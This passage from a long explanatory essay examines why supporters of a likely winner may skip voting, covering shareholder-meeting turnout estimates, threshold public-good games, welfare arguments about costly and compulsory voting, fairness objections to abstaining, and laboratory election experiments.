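and A wins if its support is higher than that. With full turnout, *p** is 42.5 percent in the example. A can therefore be the choice of shareholders as a whole with less than half of the discretionary holders behind it, because committed holders count too. But if half of B's discretionary supporters vote and none of A's do, *p** rises to 70 percent. A then loses at any level of support between 42.5 and 70 percent, although most shares are on its side.

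### Why cheaper voting can help the underdog

To find out who votes, the paper extends Myatt's turnout model, in which nobody knows exactly how popular the options are. Suppose that there are 1,000 shares, each with a different owner, and that a win is worth 1,000 to each discretionary holder. A's support among these holders is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 95 percent, and the committed lead is still 0.15. A is then always the majority's choice, so any win for B goes against the majority.

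| Cost of voting | Turnout of B's supporters | Turnout of A's supporters | Support A needs for a tie | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 58% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| 2.50 | 85% | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 56% | 55% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 49% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 84% | 46% | 3% |

Halving the cost of voting from 10 to 5 raises turnout but doubles the chance that B, the less popular option, wins, because all the new voters support B. A's supporters begin to vote only when the cost falls below 5, and the result does not improve until all of B's supporters are already voting.

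B's supporters start voting at a higher cost than A's because they think a tie is more likely. When voting costs 10, a vote is worth 10 to a supporter of B but only 5.80 to a supporter of A, even though both would be breaking the same tie. That tie requires A's support to be 58 percent, which is lower than the 70 percent that people expect on average. A's supporters take their own preference as a sign that A is popular, so they think such a low figure is unlikely, while B's supporters draw the opposite conclusion. When voting costs 5, a tie requires exactly 70 percent support for A, so both sides think it equally likely and A's supporters become willing to vote.

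Because everyone in the model has the same cost, even a small difference in the value of a vote can keep one side at home completely while the other votes. Zachariadis and colleagues call this full free riding and prove that it requires a committed lead. If costs vary from person to person, some of A's supporters always vote. But B's turnout still responds sooner when costs fall, and the chance of an unrepresentative result still rises before it falls.

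The pattern also depends on how uncertain people are about A's popularity. If they have a precise idea of it, a small change in turnout can make a tie much more likely, and supporters may be more likely to vote as their side grows stronger. The paper's estimates rule this out by assuming that every level of support within a range is equally likely. The paper argues that vague beliefs suit shareholder meetings, where there are no opinion polls.

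### What 163,000 proposals suggest

The data cover 65,022 proposals at American companies from 2003 to 2020 and 98,242 in other countries from 2013 to 2020, excluding routine business and director elections. The authors subtracted the votes of funds and insiders from the published totals and attributed the remainder to discretionary holders. On average, holders voted only 24 percent of discretionary shares in the United States and 5 percent elsewhere.

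Low turnout alone doesn't show who is staying home, and nobody polls shareholders about their preferences, so the researchers inferred preferences from the votes. They grouped similar proposals and looked for the preferences and benefit-to-cost ratio that best reproduced the discretionary votes on each side. They then calculated how often differences in turnout would make the less popular option win.

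| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary participation | 24% | 5% |
| Proposals with full free riding | 83% | 80% |
| Estimated turnout of B's discretionary supporters | 65% | 52% |
| Estimated turnout of A's discretionary supporters | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the result misses the majority's preference | 14% | 11% |

The risk varied with the subject. Among American proposals, it was highest for management proposals on restructuring, at 26 percent, and lowest for proposals on takeover defences, at 11 percent. At special meetings, it reached 32 percent. These figures are averages of estimated probabilities, so they cannot be used to identify which particular votes went the wrong way.

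The paper's figures for free riding do not all agree. It sorts proposals by whether none, some or all of A's discretionary supporters vote, so the categories cannot overlap. But its introduction also reports that all of B's supporters vote on 17 percent of American proposals and that both sides vote in part on 7 percent. Adding these to the 83 percent gives 107 percent. The 7 percent seems to be part of the 17 percent, which matches the total for proposals where some of A's supporters vote. The main American results divide the proposals differently: 77 percent with full free riding, 19 percent where all of B's supporters and some of A's vote, and 4 percent where both sides vote in part. The paper also reports no free riding on 14 percent of proposals in the United States and 11 percent elsewhere, but its detailed counts put only 14 American proposals and none from elsewhere in that group.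 The safest summary is that the model assigns roughly four fifths of proposals to full free riding.

Even so, some of A's discretionary supporters voted. In the American proposals behind the estimates, discretionary votes for A averaged 10 percent of discretionary shares, against 12 percent for B. Full free riding is only the closest fit among a few idealised patterns, and it would imply no discretionary votes for A. Still, with parameters estimated from years up to 2015, the model predicted total participation from 2016 to 2020 better than a standard statistical model did.

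### How much depends on the assumptions

Votes do not reveal the preferences of people who stayed home. Under the model, an average of 10 percent for A and 12 percent for B implies that A has many silent supporters, because the model assumes that everybody weighs the same cost against the chance of being pivotal. But the same averages could mean that support is nearly even and few people on either side care. The paper also reports the American estimates under other assumptions.

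| Assumption | Full free riding | Turnout of A's supporters | Chance of missing the majority's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 2% | 14% |
| Voting costs differ between holders | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| One in five discretionary holders can't vote | 53% | 9% | 11% |
| Insiders vote as the funds do | 88% | 3% | 7% |

The original version fitted the votes better than any of these alternatives, but some of its findings depend heavily on its assumptions. When costs vary, the share of proposals with full free riding can fall from 83 percent to zero, while the estimated risk of an unrepresentative result barely changes. That risk depends more on how insiders vote. The original estimates assume that insiders always back management, which increases the committed lead whenever funds also lean toward management. If insiders vote as funds do, the risk is half as large.

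The model also leaves out private information. A small investor might abstain because she thinks the funds know more than she does, which is the swing voter's curse, and the model would count her as a free rider or a discouraged opponent. The authors looked for signs of this by comparing common proposals with rare ones and late meetings with early ones. The main results were similar across the groups, but the model fitted common proposals and late meetings less well, even though private information should matter least in those cases.

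The estimates leave out the cases that most resemble the original club. The model applies only to contested votes, so the authors excluded proposals on which one side's committed votes could settle the result alone, and proposals that matched none of the model's patterns. That left 22,520 American proposals and 30,104 others, about a third of the total. Discretionary participation averaged 17 percent in the excluded American cases, compared with 30 percent in the cases they kept. We would expect this gap if people stay home when the result is settled, but it doesn't distinguish A's free riders from opponents who have given up.

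A win for the less popular side can be the better outcome. Suppose 40 percent of shareholders prefer B, but they care twice as much about the proposal as A's supporters do. A win for B then produces more total benefit, even though it counts as a failure of representation. Costly voting makes such a win more likely because people with more at stake are more willing to vote. Some of the 14 percent may therefore reflect strong feelings that a simple count of preferences would miss. The estimates can't show how much, because they assume that both sides care equally.

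### Where the two models disagree about voting costs

*No Midcost Democracy* and the shareholder study agree that the majority's choice is most likely to win when the cost of voting is very low or very high. They also agree that when committed and discretionary voters both lean towards A, B's supporters can at best make the race even, because A's supporters then have as much reason to vote as they do.

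In *No Midcost Democracy*, partial absenteeism, where A's discretionary supporters all stay home and some of B's vote, counts as a safe outcome. Everyone knows how popular A is, so B's supporters stop just short of A's committed total, and only chance variation in turnout can put them ahead. The shareholder estimates lead to a different conclusion because shareholders don't know how popular A is. The same turnout rate among B's supporters may then leave B far behind A or well ahead, depending on how many supporters B has. Most of the unrepresentative results in those estimates come from partial absenteeism.

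The models also differ in how they treat an empty meeting. If no discretionary voter is expected to come, a single opponent usually can't overturn the committed lead, so staying home is a stable choice for everyone. *No Midcost Democracy* includes this outcome at nearly every cost, which is one reason the majority can still win when a coin-toss equilibrium exists. Zachariadis and colleagues exclude it as a failure of coordination among B's supporters. Their model therefore makes a single prediction at each cost, and that prediction is less favourable to A.

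The practical advice therefore differs. An election designer who followed *No Midcost Democracy* would calculate the dangerous range of voting costs and set the cost outside it. In the shareholder study, the effect of a reform depends on who already votes. Its estimates suggest that slightly lowering the cost of voting would make advisory votes on executive pay less representative, because it would mainly bring out the opponents, but would make votes on restructuring proposals more representative.

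## How does this compare with free riding on a public good?

Economists use "free riding" mainly for people who enjoy a public good without paying for it. A public good, such as street lighting, has two main features: nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. A's victory has both features for people who prefer A. The club can't adopt proposal A for only the five supporters who came to the meeting, and the sixth supporter's enjoyment of the result takes nothing from theirs.

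Some definitions add that a public good is compulsory, meaning that once anyone receives it, nobody can easily avoid it, as Garrett Cullity explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. A's victory is compulsory too. Unlike street lights, which rarely face organized opposition, it is a public bad for the four opponents, who would rather not have it.

Russell Hardin, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, treats voting as collective action for the benefit of a candidate's supporters and describes Americans who don't vote as free riders. This use of the term is broader than the free-rider effect because it includes nonvoters who are indifferent or whose candidate lost.

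### What one more contribution achieves

Suppose six people decide separately whether to contribute to something they all want, and contributing costs each of them 1. The table shows what a person gains from her own contribution, before subtracting its cost, in three games.

| Number of others who contribute | Linear public good | Threshold public good (three needed) | Election against three opposing votes |
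|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the linear game, every contribution gives 0.5 to each of the six people, or 3 in total. The contributor gets back only half of what she put in, so not contributing is best whatever the others do. Each person ends up with 0 if nobody contributes and 2 if everybody does, but a lone holdout gets 2.5.

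A threshold public good is supplied only if enough people contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed a version in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or makes none. In the table, the good is worth 10 to each person and needs three contributors, so a contribution pays only if exactly two others give. Once three people are giving, none of them wants to stop and nobody else wants to join. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. Here, nobody contributing is an equilibrium too, because one contribution achieves nothing alone. (The volunteer's dilemma is the case where the threshold is one.)

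If nothing determines which three people should contribute, all six might contribute with the same probability. Two probabilities are stable in this example. If each person contributes with a probability of about 74 percent, the group gets the good 95 percent of the time. If the probability is about 12 percent, the group gets the good only 3 percent of the time.

Bolle calls Palfrey and Rosenthal's game "very close to a voting model", and the last two columns of the table are similar. In voting, however, the coin toss splits the single gain of 10 into two gains of 5, one for making a tie and one for breaking it. A more important difference is that B's supporters decide how many votes A needs. If they cast one vote instead of three, the two valuable contributions move up to the first two rows. Each vote for B makes it harder for A to win, whereas nobody in the threshold game gains by making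 the good harder to supply.

Elections also lack the refund rule that some fundraisers use, which returns contributions if the total falls short. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that such a rule can increase the expected number of contributors. Supporters of a losing candidate can't recover the time they spent voting.

Because the opponents set the threshold, supporters usually don't know exactly what it is. McBride (2003) found that a little more uncertainty about a threshold increases participation when the good is valuable enough and reduces it when the good is worth less. For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be three or four. If the good is worth 10, a fourth contribution is worth 5 in expectation, so four people can be willing to give instead of three. If the good is worth only 1.5, three people would give to meet a known threshold of three, but under uncertainty no contribution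 is worth more than 0.75, which is less than the cost of giving, so nobody gives.

A free-rider problem doesn't require that abstaining be best in every situation, as it is in the linear game, the usual textbook example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police service with millions of contributors. One person may have good reason to leave the payments to others, even though she would join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. The club member is similar, since she would go to the meeting if the others might not.

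The same entry defines a free-rider problem as a threat to the efficient supply of a good, and notes that such a problem can exist without free riding. If nobody contributes, nobody can free ride on others' contributions. In the club, the sixth supporter is free riding, but there is no free-rider problem because her absence doesn't threaten A's victory.

### Certain votes as outside supply

A supporter who stays home because A already has enough votes resembles a donor who gives less because somebody else is paying. Economists call this crowding out, and the standard model of it is still the one Bergstrom, Blume and Varian presented in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that each person in this model treats other people's gifts as extra wealth of her own that she can spend only on the public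 good.

Suppose a woman has 100 dollars and wants a park to receive half the sum of her wealth and other people's gifts. If others give 40 dollars, she wants the park to receive 70, so she gives 30. If an outside donor adds 20, she wants the park to receive 80, so she gives 20. The donor's 20 dollars crowds out 10 dollars of her gift and increases the park's funding by 10.

If the government instead taxes her 20 and spends the money on the park, her wealth falls to 80 and her gift falls to 10. The park is still worth 70, because her gift has fallen by the full amount of the tax. More generally, moving income among contributors changes neither the total supply nor anyone's private consumption, as long as each contributor loses less than they had been giving.

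Committed votes are more like the outside donor's gift, since they require nothing from the supporter. But she can't reduce her vote by a third, as she could a donation. In the earlier example with four uncertain opponents, A's first three committed votes don't crowd out her vote. The fourth does, so A still has four votes, and the only change is that she no longer has to vote.

Votes that are certain to be cast can also have effects that gifts in the standard model can't, such as encouraging other supporters to vote or, as in the tied club, lowering A's chance of winning. In the park example, more outside money always leaves a better park, and there are no opponents to provoke or discourage.

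The comparison no longer holds once A has enough votes. When others give 100 dollars or more, the woman gives nothing, although she would still enjoy a bigger park. In the club, however, a sixth certain vote for A would not change the result.

Crowding out is weaker if people enjoy the act of giving. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe this "warm glow" as one reason private gifts may not fall by as much as public spending rises. A sense of duty or a wish to stand up for A weakens free riding in the same way, because other people's votes can't satisfy it.

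### Does staying home do any harm?

In the linear game, a person who doesn't contribute saves 1 and deprives the group of 3, however many others also don't contribute. In the original club, the sixth supporter saves an evening by staying home and deprives nobody of anything, so the members are better off by 1 in total than if she had gone.

That stops being true if enough people follow her example. Suppose A has eight supporters, and the four opponents always vote. The first three supporters to stay home do no harm, because five votes are enough to win. The fourth turns a win into a tie, so A's supporters lose 40 in total and the opponents gain 20. The fifth turns the tie into a loss, with the same effect. But all five stay home for the same reason, and if they decide at the same time, none of them in particular was the fourth.

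Harm can also come from a reasonable gamble. Suppose all four opponents are sure to come, and the club member is 95 percent sure that all five of A's reliable voters will too. Otherwise, one will be missing and the vote will be tied without her. Her vote would raise A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. That is worth 0.25 to her and her evening is worth 1, so she stays home. A's six supporters, including her, would together have gained 1.5 from her vote, or 0.5 after subtracting the value of her evening. But the opponents would have lost 1, so the club as a whole would have gained only 0.5 from her vote. That is less than her evening was worth, so she was right to stay home.

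More generally, suppose one more vote for A raises A's chance of winning by Δ. If A has *a* supporters and B has *b*, and everyone values a win equally, the total benefit is

Δ × *v* × (*a* − *b*) − *c*,

while the voter herself gains Δ × *v* − *c*. The two are equal if A has exactly one more supporter than B. If A's majority is larger, she has too little incentive to vote. If the sides are equal, her vote has no net benefit to the group at all, however much she gains from it.

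### Are there too many votes or too few?

Three papers reach different conclusions about the welfare effects of voting, largely because they make different assumptions about *a* − *b* and about what a vote expresses.

In *Costly Voting*, Börgers (2001) considers an electorate in which each person is equally likely to prefer either candidate. Each vote makes every other vote less likely to be pivotal, and therefore less valuable. In *When Costly Voting is Beneficial*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018) illustrate this with two voters. In a version of their example with a win worth 10 and a voting cost of 2, the results are as follows.

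| Who votes | Expected benefit to both people | Total cost of voting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One person | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Both | 15 | 4 | 11 |

The second vote changes the result only if the two people disagree, and then one gains exactly what the other loses. Voting still raises the second voter's expected benefit by 2.5, which is more than her cost, so both vote, even though they would do better if one always stayed home.

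Börgers found that in his model everyone is better off with voluntary than compulsory voting. He also found that people would gain if slightly fewer of them voted than choose to, because staying home slightly benefits the others.

Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, keep most of this model but allow one candidate, A, to be more popular. Because of the underdog effect, people who stay home are even more likely to support A than the electorate as a whole. A pivotal extra vote for A therefore helps most of them. Encouraging everyone to vote also helps B's supporters, but it brings in more votes for A.

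Suppose 600 people prefer A and 400 prefer B, and each gains 10 if their candidate wins and bears a cost of 1 to vote. A supporter of A who is just willing to vote must expect her vote to raise A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to her and a net 200 to the electorate. An extra vote for B reduces the electorate's net benefit by about the same amount. If an incentive brings in three supporters of A for every two supporters of B, the electorate gains roughly 200 for every five extra voters.

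The case for encouraging people to vote is clearest when almost everybody agrees. Krasa and Polborn compare this situation to the private supply of a public good, "with the associated free-riding problem among the majority". If everybody prefers A, the situation is a volunteer's dilemma. In a very large electorate where the cheapest trip to the polls costs 1, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody votes. Paying 0.5 to each person who votes would cut that chance to 10 percent. It would add less than one voter on average, but every citizen would be better off by about 0.5.

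Börgers's effect still occurs in Krasa and Polborn's model. In one example with 20 citizens, everyone votes voluntarily when the sides are nearly even, so an incentive changes nothing. When A has about 60 percent support, some people with high voting costs stay home, and encouraging them to vote does slight harm because such a vote is most likely to matter by producing a 10–10 tie. When A is more popular than that, encouragement helps. Krasa and Polborn proved that the range of support in which encouragement does harm shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows.

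In a very large electorate, the best incentive in their basic model just covers the lowest voting cost. It draws only a small fraction of the population to the polls, but enough to reveal which side is larger. This works because both candidates' supporters have the same range of voting costs. If A's supporters have lower voting costs, a small payment might attract only them and elect A even when B is more popular. The best policy may then be close to compulsory voting.

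The argument changes again when some people vote out of duty. Krasa and Polborn consider a large electorate in which only these "dutiful" people vote without encouragement. If most of them prefer the same candidate as most other people, that candidate wins even when everyone else stays home. But suppose that 30 percent of people are dutiful and 60 percent of them prefer B, while 60 percent of the others prefer A. B wins, although 54 percent of the population prefers A. Making everyone vote would raise the average benefit per person from 4.6 to 5.4, which is worthwhile if the average voting cost among the other 70 percent is less than about 1.14.

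So far, each vote has reflected only the voter's own preference. *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation* (Ghosal and Lockwood, 2004) adds a question whose answer matters to everyone, such as which policy will work. Each person who attends receives an imperfect clue to the answer, so an informed vote helps others by making the group's choice more accurate.

For example, suppose three people want the same thing. Each values the right choice at 10 and is independently right 75 percent of the time. If two of them vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, the group is also right 75 percent of the time. A third vote raises this to 84 percent. The improvement is worth 0.94 to the person who casts that vote and 2.81 to the three together. If voting costs 1, she stays home, and the group loses more than she saves.

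Whether this benefit exists depends on how people vote once they arrive. Suppose a voter's clue is right 75 percent of the time but points to the candidate she likes less. If she values getting the right candidate at 7 and getting the one she likes at 3, the expected value is 5.25 from following the clue and 4.75 from following her taste, so she follows the clue and others gain from her knowledge. If the values are 6 and 4, she does better by following her taste, and others learn nothing from her vote.

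Ghosal and Lockwood found that too few people turn out when they vote on their clues, and too many when they vote on their tastes. When people vote on their clues, compulsory voting can make everyone better off than voluntary voting. These conclusions apply most directly to juries, appointment committees and town meetings, where people commit to attending before they learn much. The results are less clear-cut if voters know both their tastes and their clues before deciding whether to go. It would then help if more people came when their tastes and clues agreed, and fewer when they conflicted.

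These papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Börgers's conclusion requires that the sides be evenly matched and that votes express only private tastes. Krasa and Polborn drop only the first condition, and Ghosal and Lockwood drop only the second, by letting votes carry information. All three papers assume that nobody cares much more about the result than anyone else does.

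Chakravarty and colleagues drop that last assumption. Suppose one person values a win by A at 20 and two people value a win by B at 6 each. If voting is free, B wins and the total benefit is 12. If voting costs 4, B's supporters stay home, because a vote is worth at most 3 to them. A wins, and the total is 16 after the cost of voting. But if B's supporters valued a win at 9 each, keeping them home would require a cost of at least 4.50, which is more than the 2 gained by electing A. A voting cost can therefore raise or lower the total benefit, depending on how strongly the two sides feel.

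None of this gives the original club member a reason to go. With five certain votes, Δ is zero, so her vote doesn't affect the result. Because she is a partisan, her vote wouldn't help the others judge the proposals either. If she owes them her vote, the reason must be something other than the vote's effects.

### Does she owe the others her vote?

One possible reason is fairness. Five people gave up an evening, and the sixth gets the same result without giving up hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the usual objection to harmless free riding. The free rider has given herself a privilege that depends on other people not taking it too.

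The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed such a principle in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. Robert Nozick objected that strangers could then create debts by handing out benefits nobody had asked for, for example by throwing books into people's houses and demanding payment. John Rawls avoided this problem in *A Theory of Justice* by limiting the obligation to people who had voluntarily accepted the benefits. The club member hasn't accepted A's victory in that sense, since she would receive it whether she wanted it or not.

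But she does want it, and Hart's defenders think that some compulsory benefits create obligations. Their example is a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. Each villager would gain far more from the fence than they would lose by doing a share of the work, and the fence can't protect some houses without protecting the rest. A villager who refuses to gather wood seems to treat the others unfairly, even though she never asked for a fence.

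An election doesn't fit this example well. If the joint enterprise is getting A adopted, it benefits only A's supporters, and their opponents take the place of the tigers. If the enterprise is the practice of deciding things by vote, everyone has a share in it, but a vote for B, or even a blank ballot, would meet the obligation just as well as a vote for A. This gives the sixth supporter a reason to attend meetings but no particular duty to help A win.

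The work on a fence can also be divided. With six people instead of five, each carries less wood, so a villager who stays home makes the others work harder. But if the club member comes to the meeting, the other five still give up a whole evening each, and her evening is added to the total.

This supports the reply that an unneeded vote is no contribution. Carrying another log to a finished fence would be a gesture of solidarity, but it wouldn't keep out any more tigers. Fairness might still require her to take a turn. If the six could agree that a different one of them would stay home each time, she would have no right to stay home every time. But in the example the other five would come anyway, so there is no rotation for her to join.

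Some people may still disapprove. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) studied contributions to a public good with a threshold and asked people online how donors ought to behave. Respondents thought a donor who took advantage of the threshold was departing from accepted norms, especially when the example resembled a real charity. This shows what people expect of donors, but not whether that expectation is justified.

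People often press the objection by asking what would happen if everybody stayed home. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hardin answers that everybody won't, and that anyone who expected almost nobody else to vote should probably vote herself. This is a good answer to a prediction of disaster, but a weaker one to the charge of unfairness, which depends on what the abstainer takes for herself now, regardless of what others would do if things were different.

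### Richard Tuck's argument

The reply about unneeded votes has its own problem. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) point out in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that when a side wins by one vote, as when A wins five to four, every vote on that side was necessary. If the sixth supporter also votes and A wins six to four, no single vote was necessary. If only necessary votes count as contributions, nobody contributed to that victory.

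The political theorist Richard Tuck builds on this kind of puzzle in *Free Riding* (2008). He mainly criticizes the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that one person's contribution to a large group is too small to be worth making. Olson compared contributing to fighting a flood with a pail. Runciman, in *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, notes that voting is different, because if only one person turns up at the polling station, she decides the election.

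Tuck argues that an act can cause a result without being necessary for it. Suppose a police officer shoots and kills an armed robber while a second officer stands ready to fire if the first one misses. The first officer caused the robber's death, although the robber would have died anyway. In the same way, a vote can help cause a victory that would have happened without it, as long as it belongs to a group of votes large enough to win.

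In *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting*, Brennan (2009) gives the example of A winning by 10,000 votes to 3,999. Since 4,000 votes were enough, a randomly chosen vote for A has a 40 percent chance of being one of them. If the sixth supporter goes to the club meeting, A wins six to four when five votes would have been enough. By the same reasoning, her vote has a five in six chance of being one of those five, although it has no chance of being pivotal.

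The two ways of counting lead to different predictions. When a candidate moves from behind to slightly ahead, a supporter becomes more likely to belong to a winning group. Runciman reports that Tuck uses this to explain why popular candidates attract extra votes. Her chance falls in a landslide because more of the votes are surplus. If A had 20 votes against four, her chance would be one in four.

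Brennan replies that this makes voting rational only for people who value having helped to cause the result. At a cost of 1, the club member would have to value having helped at 1.20 or more. If she cares only about A's victory, voting is enough to get it, given what the others are doing, but so is staying home, which also leaves her free to watch television.

This seems right about what she has reason to do, but Tuck is right about how to describe her if she votes. Her vote would be as much a part of A's victory as anybody's, so the other five couldn't call it an empty gesture without saying the same of their own. Amadae, in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, makes the related criticism that even if every contribution has some effect, a person may still prefer to benefit from the others' efforts and save her own.

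### Votes cast for other reasons

The five uninformed voters came to the meeting out of habit or duty, or because they like A. They didn't come for the sixth supporter's sake, and they may not know that she exists. In a similar case, someone whose path is lit by a neighbour's porch light doesn't owe the neighbour half the electricity bill. Hart's principle concerns people who restrain themselves as part of a joint enterprise, so the objection based on it is weaker here.

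A fellow discretionary supporter would have a stronger complaint if there had been an agreement. Suppose six people had agreed to share the work of getting A adopted, and five came only because they expected everyone to do her part. If the sixth stayed home, the result would be the same and she would still save her evening, but she would have misled the others and broken an agreement they had kept.

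Even without an agreement, she depends on the five not staying home as she does. If one of them asked to stay home too, A would have only four votes, and she couldn't reasonably reply that the meeting was his job and not hers. Her position is easier to defend if she would go in his place, because she would then be using a spare evening that anyone could have had, instead of claiming a permanent exemption.

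A separate worry is that Proposal B might suit some of the five better, and she benefits because they have never checked. If she knows this and says nothing, they may have a serious complaint against her. To answer it, she would have to tell them what was in the proposals, not just come to the meeting and add a sixth vote for A. Some of them might then switch to B, so she might need to come after all.

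## Do real voters abstain for this reason?

The club member stays home because five other people have made A's victory safe. Low turnout in a one-sided race doesn't show that real voters do the same, because the trailing candidate's supporters who have given up also stay home.

### What would count as evidence

If the free-rider effect is real, turnout should fall further among A's supporters than among B's as A pulls ahead. The fall among A's supporters should also be larger the more votes they can count on, but by the pivotal-vote rule, this applies only once A is in front. Their turnout should therefore first rise and then fall as A's reliable votes increase.

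These patterns can be hard to see even if the theory is right. When A has a committed lead that B's supporters can't overcome, both sides stay home, so their turnout doesn't differ. In closer elections the predicted gap is often small. Suppose six people support A and three support B, a win is worth 100, and each person's voting cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 55. In equilibrium, the chance of being pivotal is 41 percent for a supporter of A and 45 percent for a supporter of B. These chances are close because a tie among the other voters makes a vote valuable to either side. Predicted turnout is 37 percent for A's supporters and 41 percent for B's, and detecting a four-point gap takes a great many elections.

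A turnout gap can also have causes other than free riding. B's supporters may vote at a higher rate because they care more about the result, and researchers can't tell from a secret ballot which side the abstainers were on. In a laboratory, the experimenter can address both problems by assigning people to sides at random and giving everyone the same prize for winning.

### Elections in the laboratory

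Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, ran experimental elections of this kind with 3, 9, 27 and 51 voters. The larger side had either one more member than the smaller side or twice as many. Each participant knew her own voting cost but not anyone else's. Turnout fell as the electorate grew. It was higher when the sides were nearly equal and among supporters of the less popular option. All three patterns fit the theory, but in the large electorates more people voted than the theory predicted.

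The third pattern matters most here, but it is weak in the nine-voter elections. In 450 elections with six supporters on one side and three on the other, 40 percent of the larger side voted, compared with 44 percent of the smaller side. That is close to the prediction, but the gap is only about one standard error, so we can't rule out a gap of zero from these elections alone.

Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014), in *Turnout and Power Sharing*, combined those nine-voter results with new elections, for a total of 1,900 elections and 171 students. Under the winner-take-all rule, every member of the side with more votes received 100 points. Under the proportional rule, the two sides divided the 100 points in proportion to their votes. The table shows the percentage of each side that voted.

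| Size of the two sides | Highest voting cost | Winner-take-all: smaller side | Winner-take-all: larger side | Proportional: smaller side | Proportional: larger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 30 | 62 | 64 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 and 6 | 30 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 47 |
| 2 and 7 | 30 | 49 | 36 | 60 | 42 |
| 4 and 5 | 55 | 48 | 45 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 and 6 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 48 | 31 |
| 2 and 7 | 55 | 33 | 28 | 52 | 32 |

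The winner-take-all columns allow a rough test of the first prediction. When the cost of voting was low and the split changed from five against four to seven against two, turnout fell by 28 percentage points on the larger side and 13 on the smaller side. When the cost was high, it fell by 17 and 15 points. Turnout therefore fell more on the larger side in both cases, as expected if voters free ride. But only 18 students took part in the low-cost seven-against-two elections, and none of the six winner-take-all gaps between the sides is statistically distinguishable from zero.

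In the first row, the larger side had slightly higher turnout, which the theory also predicts. If everyone else votes, a member of the five faces a 4–4 tie she can break, while a member of the four faces a 3–5 loss she can't prevent. When the cost of voting is low and the sides are nearly equal, the majority has no votes to spare. So higher turnout among the favourite's supporters doesn't always count against the theory.

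The proportional columns show a larger underdog effect, even though nobody there is relying on others to push a candidate past a winning total. If the smaller side has two votes and the larger side six, one more vote raises the smaller side's share from 25 to 33 percent, but the larger side's only from 75 to 78 percent. A supporter of the larger side still has less reason to vote because of her teammates' votes, but her own vote never becomes worthless, however many of them vote. So the underdog effect alone can't establish the kind of free riding that keeps the club member at home.

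### Underdogs who enjoy winning

Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan. Before learning her voting cost, each student named the highest cost at which she would vote, and a computer then voted or abstained for her accordingly. The researchers could therefore see in each round all the costs at which she would vote, rather than only whether she voted at one cost.

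| Size of the two sides | Smaller side: predicted | Smaller side: actual | Larger side: predicted | Larger side: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 59% | 45% | 52% |

The underdog effect is much clearer here than in the earlier experiment. But both sides voted more than the theory predicts, and the gap between them was wider than predicted because the smaller side exceeded its prediction by more. Kuo and Wang attribute the smaller side's extra turnout to the pleasure of upsetting a majority, which they estimate to be worth about 17 points on top of the ordinary prize of 100. The larger side's high turnout is then a sensible response to opponents who are unusually keen to vote.

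The smaller side tied or won 38 percent of the elections with three against six, close to the 37 percent that the predicted turnout rates imply. Kuo and Wang compare the 38 percent with a prediction of 15 percent, which makes upsets look far more common than expected. But the 15 percent counts only outright wins, not ties.

The students did adjust their limits after rounds in which a vote could have changed the result. Four training sessions, in which students saw their costs before deciding, showed no reliable underdog effect. The sample was small, but the result leaves open the possibility that asking people to plan in advance makes them act more strategically.

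### When the favourite's supporters vote more

The strongest evidence against the free-rider effect comes from larger elections and from experiments that measure what people expect. Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta (2020), in *Costly Voting: A Large-scale Real Effort Experiment*, recruited 1,200 people online and placed them in electorates of 30 or 300. To vote, participants had to work on a task rather than give up some of their earnings. Free riding should be strongest in a large one-sided election, where a supporter of the majority has many allies and almost no chance of being pivotal. These were the elections where the majority's turnout contradicted the prediction.

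Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, asked participants to predict the result before deciding whether to vote. People became steadily more likely to vote as their own side's expected advantage grew, even when they expected a landslide win and so had most reason to rely on others. The theory predicts low turnout in both expected landslide wins and expected landslide losses. Turnout was higher in elections that people expected to be close than in all the others taken together, which seems to support the theory. But that comparison combines expected landslide losses, where turnout was lowest, with expected landslide wins, where it was highest.

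This result shows how comparing turnout in close and one-sided races can mislead. Suppose that 20 percent of people vote when they expect a heavy defeat, 50 percent when they expect a close race and 60 percent when they expect an easy win. If the two one-sided groups are equally large, their average turnout is 40 percent, which is lower than in the close race even though nobody in this example is free riding on an expected win.

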